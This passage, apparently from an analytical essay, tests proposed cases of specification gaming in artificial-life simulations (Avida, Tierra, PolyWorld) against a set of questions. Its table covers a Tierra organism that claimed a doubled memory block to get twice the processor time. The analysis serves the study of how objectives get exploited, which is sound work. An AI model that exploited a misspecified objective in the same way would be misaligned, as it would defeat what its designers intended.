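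Lehman and colleagues describe a case in Avida that shows why the first question excludes an organism's own program. Some populations evolved genomes about twice as long as the ancestor's. The ancestor copies itself in a loop that checks after each copied instruction whether it has reached the end. In some organisms, a mutation added a second copy instruction to the loop, so they checked only after every two copies. An organism like this with 51 instructions checks after the 50th copy and then after the 52nd, when it has already started copying its first instruction again. It misses the end and copies 102 instructions, or two whole genomes, before it stops. Lehman and colleagues call this mechanism unanticipated and unintended. But the check that failed was part of the organism, which mutation is meant to be able to change, so the organism evaded no rule of the world.

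Ofria's filter passes all five questions. PolyWorld's cannibals pass the first, but we can't answer the second because we don't know what Yaeger required of the early versions. For the suffocating creatures in *Species*, we can't answer the first because we don't know which rule was involved. The parasites that kept evolution going without mutation pass the first four but not the fifth, because there is no sign that they gained anything.

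If the 45-instruction parasite gamed a specification, it was most plausibly the rule against writing to another organism's memory, which is the nearest thing in Tierra to a ban on interfering with neighbours. The table compares the parasite's record with the one for the organism that claimed twice its size.

| Question | 45-instruction parasite | Organism with the doubled block |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and author | Ray's rule that organisms may write only to their own memory | Ray's slicer at its size-neutral setting |
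| Purpose | To stop organisms from overwriting one another, judging by the rule itself | To avoid rewarding size as such, by Ray's explanation of the setting |
| Complied? | Yes: it wrote only where it had permission | Yes: its block of 72 earned a slice of 72 |
| Purpose defeated? | No: it left its host's code intact | Probably: its 36 instructions ran twice as often as they should have |
| Gained from the failure? | Not reached | Yes: it had twice the processor time but needed six steps instead of five for each instruction copied, so it copied itself about 67% faster (2 × 5/6 ≈ 1.67) |
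| Decision | Leave off | List, with a note about the meaning of "size" |
| What would change the decision | A requirement, written before the first run, that organisms use their own copying code | Evidence that Ray meant the memory block when he called the setting size neutral |

The parasite does not count as specification gaming under the other candidate rules either. If the rule is the slicer set to favour small organisms, the parasite benefited from being small, as Ray intended. Ray never wrote a rule that organisms must copy themselves with their own code, so the parasite could not have gamed one. The parasite did gain a great deal of speed when time slices were equal, which is probably why it looks so much like a case of gaming, but we would also expect a large gain from any successful adaptation.

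The "probably" in the other record also matters, because the answer depends on which of Ray's two meanings of "size" applies. Someone compiling a list of only clear hacks could reasonably leave the case out for this reason. If they include it, the entry should be about the slicer, because Tierra as a whole had no objective to game.

The entry would fit the columns of the unofficial copy of the list without an invented purpose. The intended goal is to give every instruction the same chance of running, whatever the size of its organism. The misspecified goal is to give each organism a time slice equal to its memory block. The behaviour is that an organism claims a block of 72 and uses half of it.
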